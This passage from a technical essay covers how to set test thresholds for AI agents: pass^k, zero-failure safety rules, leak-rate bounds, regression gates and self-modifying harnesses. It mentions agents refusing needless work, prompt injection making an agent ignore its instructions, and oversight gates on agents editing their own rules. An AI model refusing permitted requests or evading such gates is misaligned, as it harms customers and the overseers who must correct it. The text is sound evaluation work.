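The natural choice of k is the number of times a user will repeat the same task over the period the company cares about. Suppose some customers are shopkeepers who each send five near-identical refund requests a month, and the company wants 95% of these shopkeepers to have no failures in a month. It should require a pass^5 of 95%. If all the tasks are equally hard, the agent needs a pass rate of 0.95^(1/5), or about 99%, on each trial. As a rule of thumb, the permitted failure rate per trial is the permitted failure rate for the whole series divided by k, here 5%/5 = 1%.

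The next table gives the pass rate that an agent needs on equally hard tasks.

| Required pass^k | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 96.5% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

When tasks differ in difficulty, an agent with an average pass rate as low as 95% can meet the same 95% requirement if it always passes 95% of the tasks and never passes the rest. With the 99% agent, each shopkeeper has about a 5% chance of a bad month, whereas with the other agent, the same one in twenty shopkeepers gets a failure on every request, every month. The company may want a separate limit on how many tasks the agent never passes.

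pass^k is the wrong measure for a customer who makes five different requests. If the requests are a random selection from the company's usual mix, the chance that all five succeed is the average pass rate to the fifth power, whether the agent's failures cluster or not. An agent that always passes 90% of tasks has a pass^5 of 90%, but such a customer would get five successes only 59% of the time. And if most customers contact the company once a year, k should be 1, which is just an ordinary pass-rate floor.

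A single request can require an agent to repeat the same task many times. If an agent has to correct the address on 20 orders for one customer and nobody checks its work, it must get all 20 right to satisfy that customer.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum results before the runs begin. The same applies to k, because a team that chose it after seeing the results could give GPT-4o-mini any airline score from 8.0% to 29.6%. The paper also suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. But a company that adds runs only to tasks with mixed results will overestimate pass^k, because some of the tasks that passed every run did so by luck. For example, a task with a 90% pass rate has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row.

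The threshold also needs to allow for some failures. If the company required an agent to pass all five trials on all 200 tasks, an agent that passes 99.9% of trials would fail the test 63% of the time. Companies generally require a 100% pass rate only on tests for dangerous behaviour.

### When the rule rejects a more capable agent

Milletarì and Kundu cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) for the finding that models can become more capable without becoming comparably more reliable. A rule requiring success on every repeated trial can therefore block an upgrade that a pass-rate floor would accept.

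Suppose the incumbent always passes 170 of the 200 tasks and never passes the other 30, so its pass rate and its pass^4 are both 85%. A candidate passes each task 95% of the time, so its pass^4 is 81%. A gate that requires a pass^4 of 85% will usually reject the candidate, even though the candidate fails a third as often as the incumbent.

With the costs from the previous section ($6 saved by a success, $44 lost by a failure and $1 to run the agent), the incumbent loses an average of $2.50 per request and the candidate earns an average of $2.50. If customers make occasional, varied requests, rejecting the candidate is a mistake that costs the company an average of $5 per request.

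Rejecting the candidate could be right if the incumbent's failures are predictable. For example, the 30 tasks it can't do might all be complaints about damaged goods. The company could then send those complaints to staff and leave the other 85% of requests to the agent, which would handle them without failures and earn $5 on each, or $4.25 averaged over all requests. That beats the candidate, whose failures could occur in any kind of request.

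Retries favour the candidate if software can detect a failed attempt before it does harm. A second attempt then raises the candidate's success rate from 95% to 99.75%, while the incumbent would fail the same tasks again. But a company shouldn't assume it will detect the failures. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without an error message.

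The rejection may also be right if customers repeat the same request and leave after the first failure. Over four requests, the incumbent keeps 85% of such customers and the candidate keeps 81%. Over eight, the candidate keeps only 66%, but over three it is slightly ahead, at 86%. The choice depends on k, so the company needs evidence about how often customers repeat a request.

A smaller reversal of this kind appears in the desktop tests. With randomness turned off, the Qwen model passed 29.3% of single trials and OpenCUA passed 25.9%, but OpenCUA had the higher pass^3, at 18.0% against 16.6%. That 1.4-point difference is about five tasks and could be due to chance. Selecting the model with the higher pass^3 would still have meant choosing OpenCUA, even though it failed more often.

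### What the extra trials cost

The company needs at least k trials of each task to estimate pass^k. At a dollar a trial, running 200 tasks four times each costs $800 for the candidate, and testing the incumbent the same way doubles the total. Simulated customers add to the cost. In Yao and colleagues' tests, each shop trial cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so eight trials of all 115 tasks would have cost about $560.

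Running only k trials per task is cheap but gives a noisy estimate. For an agent that passes each task 90% of the time, the standard error of pass^4 on 200 tasks is 3.4 percentage points with four trials per task, 2.3 with eight and 1.6 with sixteen. Running four trials on each of 400 tasks costs the same as running eight on each of 200, and gives a standard error of 2.4 points, which is almost as good. As with the plain pass rate, adding tasks is better than adding trials when an agent's failures cluster on certain tasks.

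A higher k makes differences between agents look larger without making them easier to detect. Two agents that pass each task 94% and 95% of the time differ by one point on single trials and by 3.4 points on pass^4. But with four trials of each of the 200 tasks, the standard error also rises, from about 0.8 points for the pass rate to about 2.7 for pass^4. A company that chooses pass^4 because it seems more sensitive will be no better at telling these two agents apart than if it had used the same 800 trials to compare their pass rates.

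If the company needs only the share of tasks that pass all k trials, it can stop running a task at its first failure. This saves little with a good agent. At a 90% pass rate and k = 4, the average task still takes 3.4 trials. At a 30% pass rate and k = 5, it takes only 1.4, so the company can reject a poor candidate after running less than a third of the trials.

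## Zero-failure rules for dangerous behaviour

Companies often allow no failures in tests for the most harmful behaviour, such as leaking personal data or sending money to the wrong account. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* applies this principle to banks' agents, so one failed safety requirement blocks approval, however good the average performance is.

A company can tolerate a very small leak rate in principle and still be right to reject any candidate that leaks in testing. Suppose that the customer-service agent's only mistake is leaking customers' bank details, and that each leak costs the company $50,000. If each request handled correctly saves $6 and every request costs $1 to run, the agent breaks even when it leaks on about one request in 10,000. An agent within this limit would have at most a 2% chance of leaking in 200 trials, so a single leak is strong evidence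 that the true rate is too high.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, recommends running each safety case three to five times and requiring every trial to pass, because a forbidden action in one trial out of five would still be a breach in real use. That is a good reason to reject an agent that fails, but an agent that passes five trials could still be dangerous.

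### What a clean result proves

If an agent leaks on a fraction p of requests and the trials are independent, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n trials without a leak. The 95% upper bound on its leak rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

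After five clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is 45%. The agent probably doesn't leak that often, but five trials can't rule it out. Rarer leaks are also easy to miss. If an agent leaks on 1% of requests, five trials have only a 5% chance of exposing it.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on leak rate | Chance of catching a 1% leak rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% leak rate |
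|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Most publicly available AI safety tests are too small to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model with this rate would have a 73% chance of showing no failures on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a result with no failures there puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate, which is still above one in a thousand.

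Even a leak rate of one in 1,000 may be far too high. If the company handles 1,000 requests a day, that rate would mean about one leak a day. To show that the rate is below the break-even rate of one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a leak, which would cost $30,000 per candidate at a dollar a trial. To have an 80% chance of passing, the agent needs a leak rate of about one in 130,000, far below the limit.

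### Repeating one case and pooling many

If the company runs one refund request 3,000 times without a leak, it learns about that request but very little about others. It could instead write 600 different cases, run each five times and pool the results. The 0.1% bound then applies to the average leak rate across customers' requests, but only if the 3,000 trials are independent and the cases are a random sample of what customers will ask.

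If certain requests always cause a leak and the rest never do, the four extra runs of each case add no information, and the bound is about 3/600, or 0.5%. In practice the right bound lies between 0.1% and 0.5%, but the company can't tell where in that range if no run leaks. So adding cases is better than adding repeats, as with pass rates.

A pooled result with no failures doesn't show that each case is safe. An agent that leaks 20% of the time on one wording has a 33% chance of passing all five trials of it. If ordinary customers almost never use that wording, it hardly affects the average leak rate. But a fraudster who finds it can keep using it and has an 89% chance of getting a leak within ten attempts, so a bound for typical customers doesn't apply to people who are looking for weaknesses.

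Published zeros can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected results from AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. The paper adds that a reported 0% doesn't establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials or explains the rounding, since four failures in 1,000 would round to 0%.

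### The classic argument against relying on tests

Engineers who build aircraft controls faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that tests could not establish the reliability such software needs. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure.

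One proposed solution was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded that proving shared failures to be rare enough would take as much testing as proving a single program reliable enough. The same objection applies to adding a second model to check an agent. If each misses one leak in a thousand, the pair may miss far more than one in a million, because a confusing request can make both miss the same leak.

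Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They calculated that, for an observer with no other information, a system that has run for some period without failing has a 50% chance of failing within the next period of the same length. If the customer-service agent handled 3,000 requests without a leak, it would therefore have a 50% chance of a leak in the next 3,000 and a 91% chance in the next 30,000.

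Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take only 16 days. A company can also test a customer-service agent quickly by running thousands of simulated conversations at once. In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But they wrote that once long tests are practical, the reliability of the test equipment and its verdicts becomes a larger source of doubt.

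### Using evidence from before the test

A company can run fewer trials if it already has good reason to think that the agent is safe. Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with whatever prior beliefs an assessor can defend and worst-case assumptions about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, gives "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³" as an example of such a belief.

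Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the customer-service agent can't leak bank details, because its account has no permission to read them. The worst assumption about the other 10% is that the leak rate is exactly one in a thousand, since any higher rate would be easier to detect. After n clean trials, the company's confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand is

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

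This reaches 95% after about 750 trials. If the engineers start out only 50% sure, they need about 2,940, which saves almost no trials. So the prior evidence has to be strong to reduce the number of trials much.

A good record with earlier releases is usually too weak to show that the next one is safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development process has succeeded all n times, an observer with no other information should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. After ten safe releases, that is 92%. Weak prior evidence matters even more when trials might depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under the most cautious beliefs consistent with the evidence, additional clean runs can eventually reduce confidence that a system meets its target.

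Measurement can still be useful despite these difficulties. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. It also argues that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Putting limits outside the model

Making the harmful action impossible provides the strongest prior evidence. For example, the company can program its refund tool to reject any payment over $200 or to an account other than the one the customer paid from. Song recommends this arrangement, in which the model proposes actions and separate software decides whether to carry them out. The limit then holds even if a malicious message causes the agent to ignore its instructions.

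Such a rule takes a few lines of code, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a language model. Littlewood and Strigini likewise advised putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. They cited British nuclear industry guidelines under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower overall risk had to add other safeguards.

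With such limits, the company can apply the zero-failure rule to completed harms and count blocked attempts separately. If the agent attempts a forbidden refund in 1% of trials, no customer loses money, but the company depends heavily on the refund tool to block these attempts. Attempts are also common enough to measure with a few hundred trials.

External limits can't prevent every harm. An agent that needs to read a customer's account to answer questions could still reveal the account's contents to the wrong person. The limits also need testing by people who try to get around them, since one successful attempt disproves a claim that the agent can't exceed its permissions.

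### Releasing in stages

A company can also gather evidence from real use while limiting the damage from failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which engineers start with a small deployment and expand it as safe operation supports more confident predictions. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure, which could help a company decide how large the next stage should be.

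Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough estimate of the risk. After 3,000 clean trials, an observer with no other information would put the chance of no leak in the next 300 requests at 91%. If the company made each stage a tenth as large as the total number of clean trials and requests before it, the chance of passing each stage would stay at 91%, and the total would reach 30,000 after about 25 stages. But the chance of completing all those stages without a leak would be only 10%. Staged release limits how many customers a fault affects before the company stops, but some may still be harmed. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start under less stringent requirements, provided everyone recognised this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

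Real use counts as leak-free only if the company would notice a leak. A change to the agent, such as an edited prompt, could introduce a new fault, but earlier safe operation can still count as evidence if there is good reason to believe the change didn't make the agent more dangerous. A company that edits its prompt every week would have to rely on that belief constantly.

### False alarms and missed failures

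A grader that wrongly reports a leak in 0.1% of trials will produce an average of three false alarms in 3,000 trials. A zero-failure rule would then have a 1 − 0.999^3000, or 95%, chance of rejecting a completely harmless agent. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-alarm rate below about one in 58,000.

The simplest remedy is to have people check every alarm, which takes little time when there are only a few. They should use a definition of a leak that the company wrote before the test, because a team that wants to release its agent will be tempted to explain away a real one. Even careful reviewers sometimes disagree. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters agreed on all but one of 360 safety cases (99.72%). At that rate, reviewers would disagree on about eight of 3,000 cases, and any of those could decide whether the agent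 passed.

Song counts a safety trial as a failure if the grader can't reach a verdict. This stops unclear cases from passing but increases false rejections. Song also recommends checking safety rules with ordinary code where possible. For example, a program can search an agent's messages for a customer's exact account number, though it may miss a number spelled out in words.

Checking alarms doesn't find the leaks a grader misses. If the grader misses one in five leaks, 3,000 apparently clean trials give an upper bound of 0.125% on the leak rate, instead of 0.1%. The company can measure the miss rate by giving the grader transcripts with known leaks, but by the rule of three, a grader that catches all 100 planted leaks could still miss up to 3% of leaks.

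A zero-failure rule is also little help when the version already in use fails it. In *PresenceBench*, the ordinary models had one safety failure in 72 cases and the same models with an added "orchestration" policy had six, a difference that could be due to chance. A zero-failure rule would reject both. The company needs to decide in advance what to do then, such as turning off the affected feature until one version passes.

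### Agents that pass by refusing

An agent that refuses every request is useless, but it passes any zero-failure rule because it will never leak data or send a wrong refund. An agent that is too incompetent to do harm can also pass without deserving to.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safe behaviour from inability to act in tests of agents that operate phones. On 102 difficult cases, the GELab-Zero 4B model acted safely in 38.2%, acted unsafely in 20.6% and did nothing useful in the other 41.2%. Counting only unsafe actions would make it look about 79% safe, but when it took a relevant action, it acted safely only 65% of the time. A later version that was better at using phones but no more careful would do more harm.

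Safety instructions can also make a capable agent refuse too much. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) tested three models on ordinary tasks with and without added safety rules. The rules reduced the average task-completion score by 5%. Suppose they made the customer-service agent refuse an extra 5% of requests, which staff then handled at a loss of $6 each. That would cost the company an average of 30 cents per request. At $50,000 per leak, the rules would save money overall if they prevented more than one leak in about 167,000 requests. Refusals do more harm when a customer needs urgent help, such as freezing a stolen card.

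Testers can measure needless refusals by pairing each dangerous request with a harmless one that looks similar. For example, an agent should refuse to give a stranger a customer's address but should help the customer correct it. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) uses 300 matched pairs of unsafe and safe tasks. One of its measures gives credit only when the agent behaves correctly on both tasks in a pair, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

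Song proposes limiting how often the agent refuses a request or hands it to staff when it had the information and authority to act. Song also proposes taking account of how many cases staff can review. If a company receives 1,000 requests a day and staff can handle 60, the agent can pass on at most 6%, including the cases it is right to pass on. Needless refusals are usually frequent enough for an ordinary pass-rate test to detect, so testing for them takes far fewer trials than the zero-failure rule requires.

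## Rules against making working tasks fail

The new prompt that took the customer-service agent from 180 passes on 200 tasks to 184 may have broken some tasks while fixing others. Suppose the agent now passes 12 tasks it used to fail and fails 8 it used to pass. The prompt satisfies a rule against a lower average because the total went up, but the eight new failures violate a rule against pass-to-fail flips. A margin rule allows a limited loss on a protected set, a group of tasks the company has chosen to guard. If the company protects its refund tasks and tolerates a loss of two, the decision depends on how many of the eight failures involve refunds.

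### Why a ban on flips rejects almost everything

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on each of 200 tasks, and the company tests an exact copy of it. Each task has a 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, chance of passing with the original and failing with the copy, so on average 9.5 tasks flip from pass to fail. The chance that none do is 0.9525^200, or about one in 17,000, so a rule that bans such flips would almost always reject the copy. A candidate that succeeds 99% of the time fails only a fifth as often as the original, but the rule would still reject it 85% of the time.

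*HarnessX*'s rule against breaking even one solved task therefore suits only agents whose results hardly vary. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this variation to "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which pass on some runs and fail on others without any change to the program.

Allowing a few flips helps only if the allowance is about as large as the noise. The 0.5% limit for credit-processing agents would permit no flips here, because 0.5% of 190 passing tasks is less than one task. To accept the exact copy 95% of the time, the company would have to allow 15 flips. But then, about 70% of the time, it would accept a candidate that had completely broken five tasks.

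Running the flipped tasks again works better. If the company gives each one three more trials and counts it as broken only when at least two of them fail, it rejects the exact copy 7% of the time. The extra trials cost about $29 at a dollar each. This procedure catches a completely broken task 95% of the time, but a task whose success rate has dropped to 50% only 24% of the time.

Detecting a partial decline in a single task takes many more runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 20 to 50 runs for regression tests, which would cost $4,000 to $10,000 on 200 tasks. It also recommends a "flakiness budget" for each test, under which a pass rate of 85–95% is acceptable but a test that passes 40–60% of the time should be redesigned.

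*CASPER* (2026) considers the less resource-intensive option of looking for declines in "slices", or groups of related tasks on which the system performs about equally well. For example, ten tasks about changing a delivery address could form one slice, which gives more evidence of a decline than any single task.

### Setting a margin

*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant decline in quality. This definition stops noise from blocking good candidates, but a small test can miss a large decline. Suppose a candidate breaks 16 of the 200 tasks and fixes 8, so its score drops from 180 to 172. McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks broken with the number fixed, doesn't find this drop significant at the 5% level, so a rule that rejects only significant declines would accept the candidate.

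A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. Here the observed loss is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.4, so the 95% lower confidence bound is a loss of 8 points. The candidate fails a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin because the company can't rule out a larger loss.

The company can base the margin on costs. With the figures used earlier, a failure costs $50 more than a success, so each point of lost pass rate costs 50 cents per request. If the candidate is 50 cents cheaper to run per request, the company can lose up to one point of pass rate without losing money. If the candidate has no other advantage, the company has no reason to accept any loss, and it uses a margin only because no test can rule out a very small loss.

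Small margins require many test tasks. Suppose both versions succeed on each task 95% of the time. For an 80% chance of accepting the candidate, the company needs about 235 tasks for a 5-point margin, 1,470 for a 2-point margin and 5,900 for a 1-point margin. At a dollar a trial, running both versions on 5,900 tasks would cost $11,800. A company that can't afford this should admit that it is accepting the risk of a larger loss.

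If the company protects the 190 or so tasks that the incumbent passed in its latest run, even an exact copy of the incumbent will seem to lose about 5 points on them, because some of those passes were lucky. The company can avoid this by choosing the tasks first and then running both versions again.

### Small losses that add up

Like a fixed floor, a margin can let small losses accumulate from one release to the next. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep": each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was compared with, and eventually an approved drug is much worse than the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied the same problem in software that diagnoses patients. It counted an update as acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the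 software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and improved at least one of them.

In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Every update was within the margin, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. After eight updates, both would be 5 points below where they started. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version allowed this decline.

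Comparing each update with the first version also worked badly. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better. Once it was well above its starting level, the policy accepted updates that undid most of the improvement.

Feng and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each update with every version approved so far, using stricter tests to control errors over many rounds. This prevented the steady decline in the simulations. But when updates alternated between better and worse, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance, because its looser tests approved good updates more readily.

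To use this method for agents, the company has to keep old versions working. That may be impossible once a provider retires the underlying model. Saved results can still show how an old version did on old tasks, but not on new ones.

### Limiting how much a new model changes

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built an early gate for machine-learning models. It let engineers write conditions about the accuracy of the new model (n), the accuracy of the old model (o) and the share of predictions that differ between the two (d). For example:

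n − o > 0.02 and d < 0.1

One rule accepted a new model if it was more than two points more accurate than the old one and changed fewer than 10% of predictions. Engineers also chose an error tolerance, such as one point, and a reliability, such as 99.99%. They could set the rule to either reject or accept the model when there was too little data to tell whether a condition held. In these unclear cases, the team recommended rejecting the model if the condition required an improvement and accepting it if the condition limited changes.

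The system then calculated how many examples people had to label with correct answers. This table gives the number needed to test 32 successive models at 99.99% reliability.

| Condition | Error tolerance | Labels if developers don't see results | Labels if developers see every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy, or limit on changes | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| Minimum accuracy, or limit on changes | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
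| Gain over the old model | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| Gain over the old model | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Testing for improvement takes about four times as many labels as testing one model's accuracy, because the system has to estimate two accuracies, each with half the permitted error. Testing also takes more labels when developers see the results, because they can tailor their next model to the test.

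Limiting d, the share of predictions that change, means the test needs far fewer labels, because an example on which both models give the same answer can't contribute to the difference in their accuracy. With at most 10% of predictions changed, Renggli and colleagues needed about 29,000 labels for a one-point tolerance when developers don't see results, and 67,000 when they do. They could also wait for each new model and label only the examples on which it disagreed with the old one. This took 2,188 labels per model, or about three hours of work at five seconds a label.

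The team tried the system on eight successive models that a developer had entered in a competition to detect emotions in text. The standard calculation required 44,268 labels, but 5,509 were enough for two of the three conditions they tested, and for the third with a slightly larger tolerance. Under all three conditions, the system kept the seventh model in use and rejected the eighth, consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data.

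These savings mostly depend on features of simple classifiers that agents lack. A classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so an exact copy has a d of zero. But the agent passes 95% of trials, so an exact copy of it would get a different result on 9.5% of tasks, just under a 10% limit. Two agents' conversations also almost always differ in wording, so the company can't skip the tasks on which their answers match and has to run and grade every task.

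A limit on how many answers can change also blocks large improvements, because a model that changes only 10% of its answers can't become 20 points more accurate. Renggli and colleagues wanted a large change to prompt an investigation, which makes sense when other software relies on the model but less sense for an agent that fails half its tasks.

### Weighing fixes against new failures

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a gate that counts both the tasks a candidate change fixes and the tasks it breaks. In each round, the system analyses the agent's failures, produces one candidate and runs it on the same development tasks. The gate's decision also depends on whether the fixes address the kind of failure the candidate was meant to address. There is no universal threshold, so each team has to decide how many new failures it will accept.

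On a benchmark of tool-use tasks, the gate accepted a candidate with 38 fixes and 4 new failures but rejected one with 42 fixes and 28 new failures. A rule based on the average would have accepted the rejected candidate, whose net gain of 14 tasks was larger than those of several candidates that the gate accepted later.

Zhang also ran the system without the flip gate on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. New failures across all releases rose from 18 to 95, and four releases exceeded a preset limit on new failures, compared with none under the full system. However, the final score on separate test tasks was slightly higher without the gate, at 35.0% versus 34.2%.

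The flip gate made releases less disruptive, but there is no evidence that it produced a better final agent. Users who depend on particular features may well value the stability. But the results may not carry over to less consistent agents. In the tool-use tests, accepted candidates broke at most 0.7% of previously passing tasks, while random variation alone would make a copy of the 95% agent fail 5% of them.

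The gate in *Self-Harness* uses two sets of tasks. The agent bases its edits on failures in the held-in tasks and never sees the held-out tasks. The gate runs each task twice and adds up the passes. It accepts an edit if the number of passes falls on neither set and rises on at least one:

change on held-in tasks ≥ 0, change on held-out tasks ≥ 0, and at least one change > 0

Under this rule, an edit can't offset losses on held-out tasks with gains on the tasks that inspired it. But the rule compares only totals, so an edit could break five held-out tasks, fix five others and still pass. If ties are uncommon, an edit that makes no difference would pass by luck about 30% of the time, compared with nearly half the time under a rule that uses a single set.

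When several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them and adopts the result without first testing the combination against the old harness. Two edits that each help on their own could interfere with each other.

Zhang and colleagues found that the final harness scored higher on both sets for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with overall gains of 3.5 to 40.6 points. The rule partly ensures this result, since it rejects any edit that lowers the measured score on either set. The largest gains are far too big to be luck, but the smallest held-out gain, from 48.5% to 50.0%, is one extra pass in 66 attempts.

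*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested self-built harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Gains on development tasks often failed to carry over to unseen ones, and harnesses that started out strong sometimes got worse. Choosing the saved version with the best development score raised the average gain on unseen tasks from 2.80 to 4.53 points. In nine cases, that version was the original.

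### Protected cases in the Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent's fix for one problem causes another. When the paper's system detects that an agent is stuck or getting worse, it prompts the agent to write itself a new rule. For example, a customer-service agent might write a rule to check the order number before issuing a refund. The agent can use the rule provisionally, but separate software that the agent can't edit determines whether the rule becomes permanent.

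Where possible, the gate replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent had scored well on at least some measures. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. A rule becomes permanent only if it raises the target measure by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and lowers no measure by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

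The researchers compared the same agent with and without this system in 16 matched pairs. They used four models and four sets of tasks: 168 tasks in everyday apps, 10 command-line tasks, 50 airline customer-service tasks, and 114 retail customer-service tasks. They planned four trials of every task.

The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system kept 1,244. After replays, the gate accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had improved their target but damaged protected behaviour, and 172 had not improved their target enough. If the gate had checked only whether a rule fixed its target, it would also have accepted the 211 rules that appeared harmful, and they would have made up a third of the rules it accepted after replays.

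The true number of harmful rules could be higher or lower than 211. Two protected sessions can't reveal most side effects, so some accepted rules may have done damage elsewhere. But noise could have caused some of the rejections. If a replay involves 20 comparisons and each has an independent 2% chance of showing a drop of 0.05 from noise, a harmless rule would be rejected about a third of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays would produce the same result. Some of the drops were large, however, including a fall of 0.60 in task completion.

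The gate can't replay the command-line tasks, so for those it checked the next three sessions for the original failure. This method doesn't cover protected behaviour, and it rejected no rules in any of the four command-line runs.

Agents with the system had higher average task-completion scores in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. In those two pairs, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 for GPT-5.6 Terra on the app tasks and from 0.669 to 0.701 for Claude Sonnet 5 on the retail tasks. The share of tasks passed on all four trials was higher in 12 pairs and tied in four. The share passed on the first trial was higher in 14, tied in one and lower in one.

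These results don't show how much the gate contributed, because the researchers never tested a version that kept every rule the agents wrote. The whole system also raised costs by 72% and made runs roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

One agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, got worse on the app tasks as its rules accumulated. Its advantage over the version without the system fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule that became permanent had passed the gate. The rules may have conflicted, or the agent may have had trouble finding the relevant ones among so many. The trend had a p-value of 0.02, but the researchers examined five such trends, so the chance of at least one result this extreme by luck was about 10%.

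The system also checked the full collection of rules by replaying saved failures and looking for drops of at least 0.05 in any session. This check could miss a small decline spread over many other tasks. A rule against a lower average across a broad set of tasks would have been more likely to detect it. The company therefore needs to test the combined changes from time to time, even if it has tested each one separately.

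### How much improvement makes up for possible losses

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculate how much a candidate has to gain on failed tasks to make up for what it might lose on working ones. Let Z be the share of tasks that the incumbent fails, and let L be the points that the candidate adds to the overall score by doing better on those tasks. The overall change is then

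L + (1 − Z) × average change on working tasks

Suppose the company limits the average change on working tasks, up or down, to δ. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss, which lowers the overall score by (1 − Z)δ. The candidate is therefore sure to be better overall if

L > (1 − Z)δ

If Z is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, L has to exceed 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 points. In a suite of 200 tasks, the incumbent passes 160 and fails 40. A 5% loss on the 160 working tasks is eight tasks, so the candidate has to fix more than eight of the 40 failures. A 4-point gain on the full suite therefore requires a 20-point gain on the failed tasks.

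The "Two-Gate" rule sets a minimum gain on failed tasks and a maximum change on working tasks, based on test results and with allowances for measurement error. A task that the incumbent passes only some of the time counts partly as failed and partly as working.

Noise is also a problem for this rule, because random gains and losses don't cancel when the rule adds up their absolute sizes. If the company ran the 95% agent and an exact copy three times each on every task, the average absolute change would be 8.6 points, well over the 5-point limit. Getting the average below 5 points would take more than 20 runs of each version per task.

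An average limit, like an average pass rate, can hide serious damage to a small group of tasks. If the limit δ is 5 points, a candidate could fail every task in a group that makes up 5% of the working tasks and still meet the limit. Cai and colleagues suggest limiting the average change among the most affected tasks instead. This protects every group above a chosen size, but protecting groups as small as 5% can take about 20 times as much data in the worst case.

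### The performance ceiling

The Two-Gate rule becomes impossible to pass once the incumbent is good enough, because too few failures remain to fix. With pass-or-fail tasks and a δ of 5 points, the requirements are:

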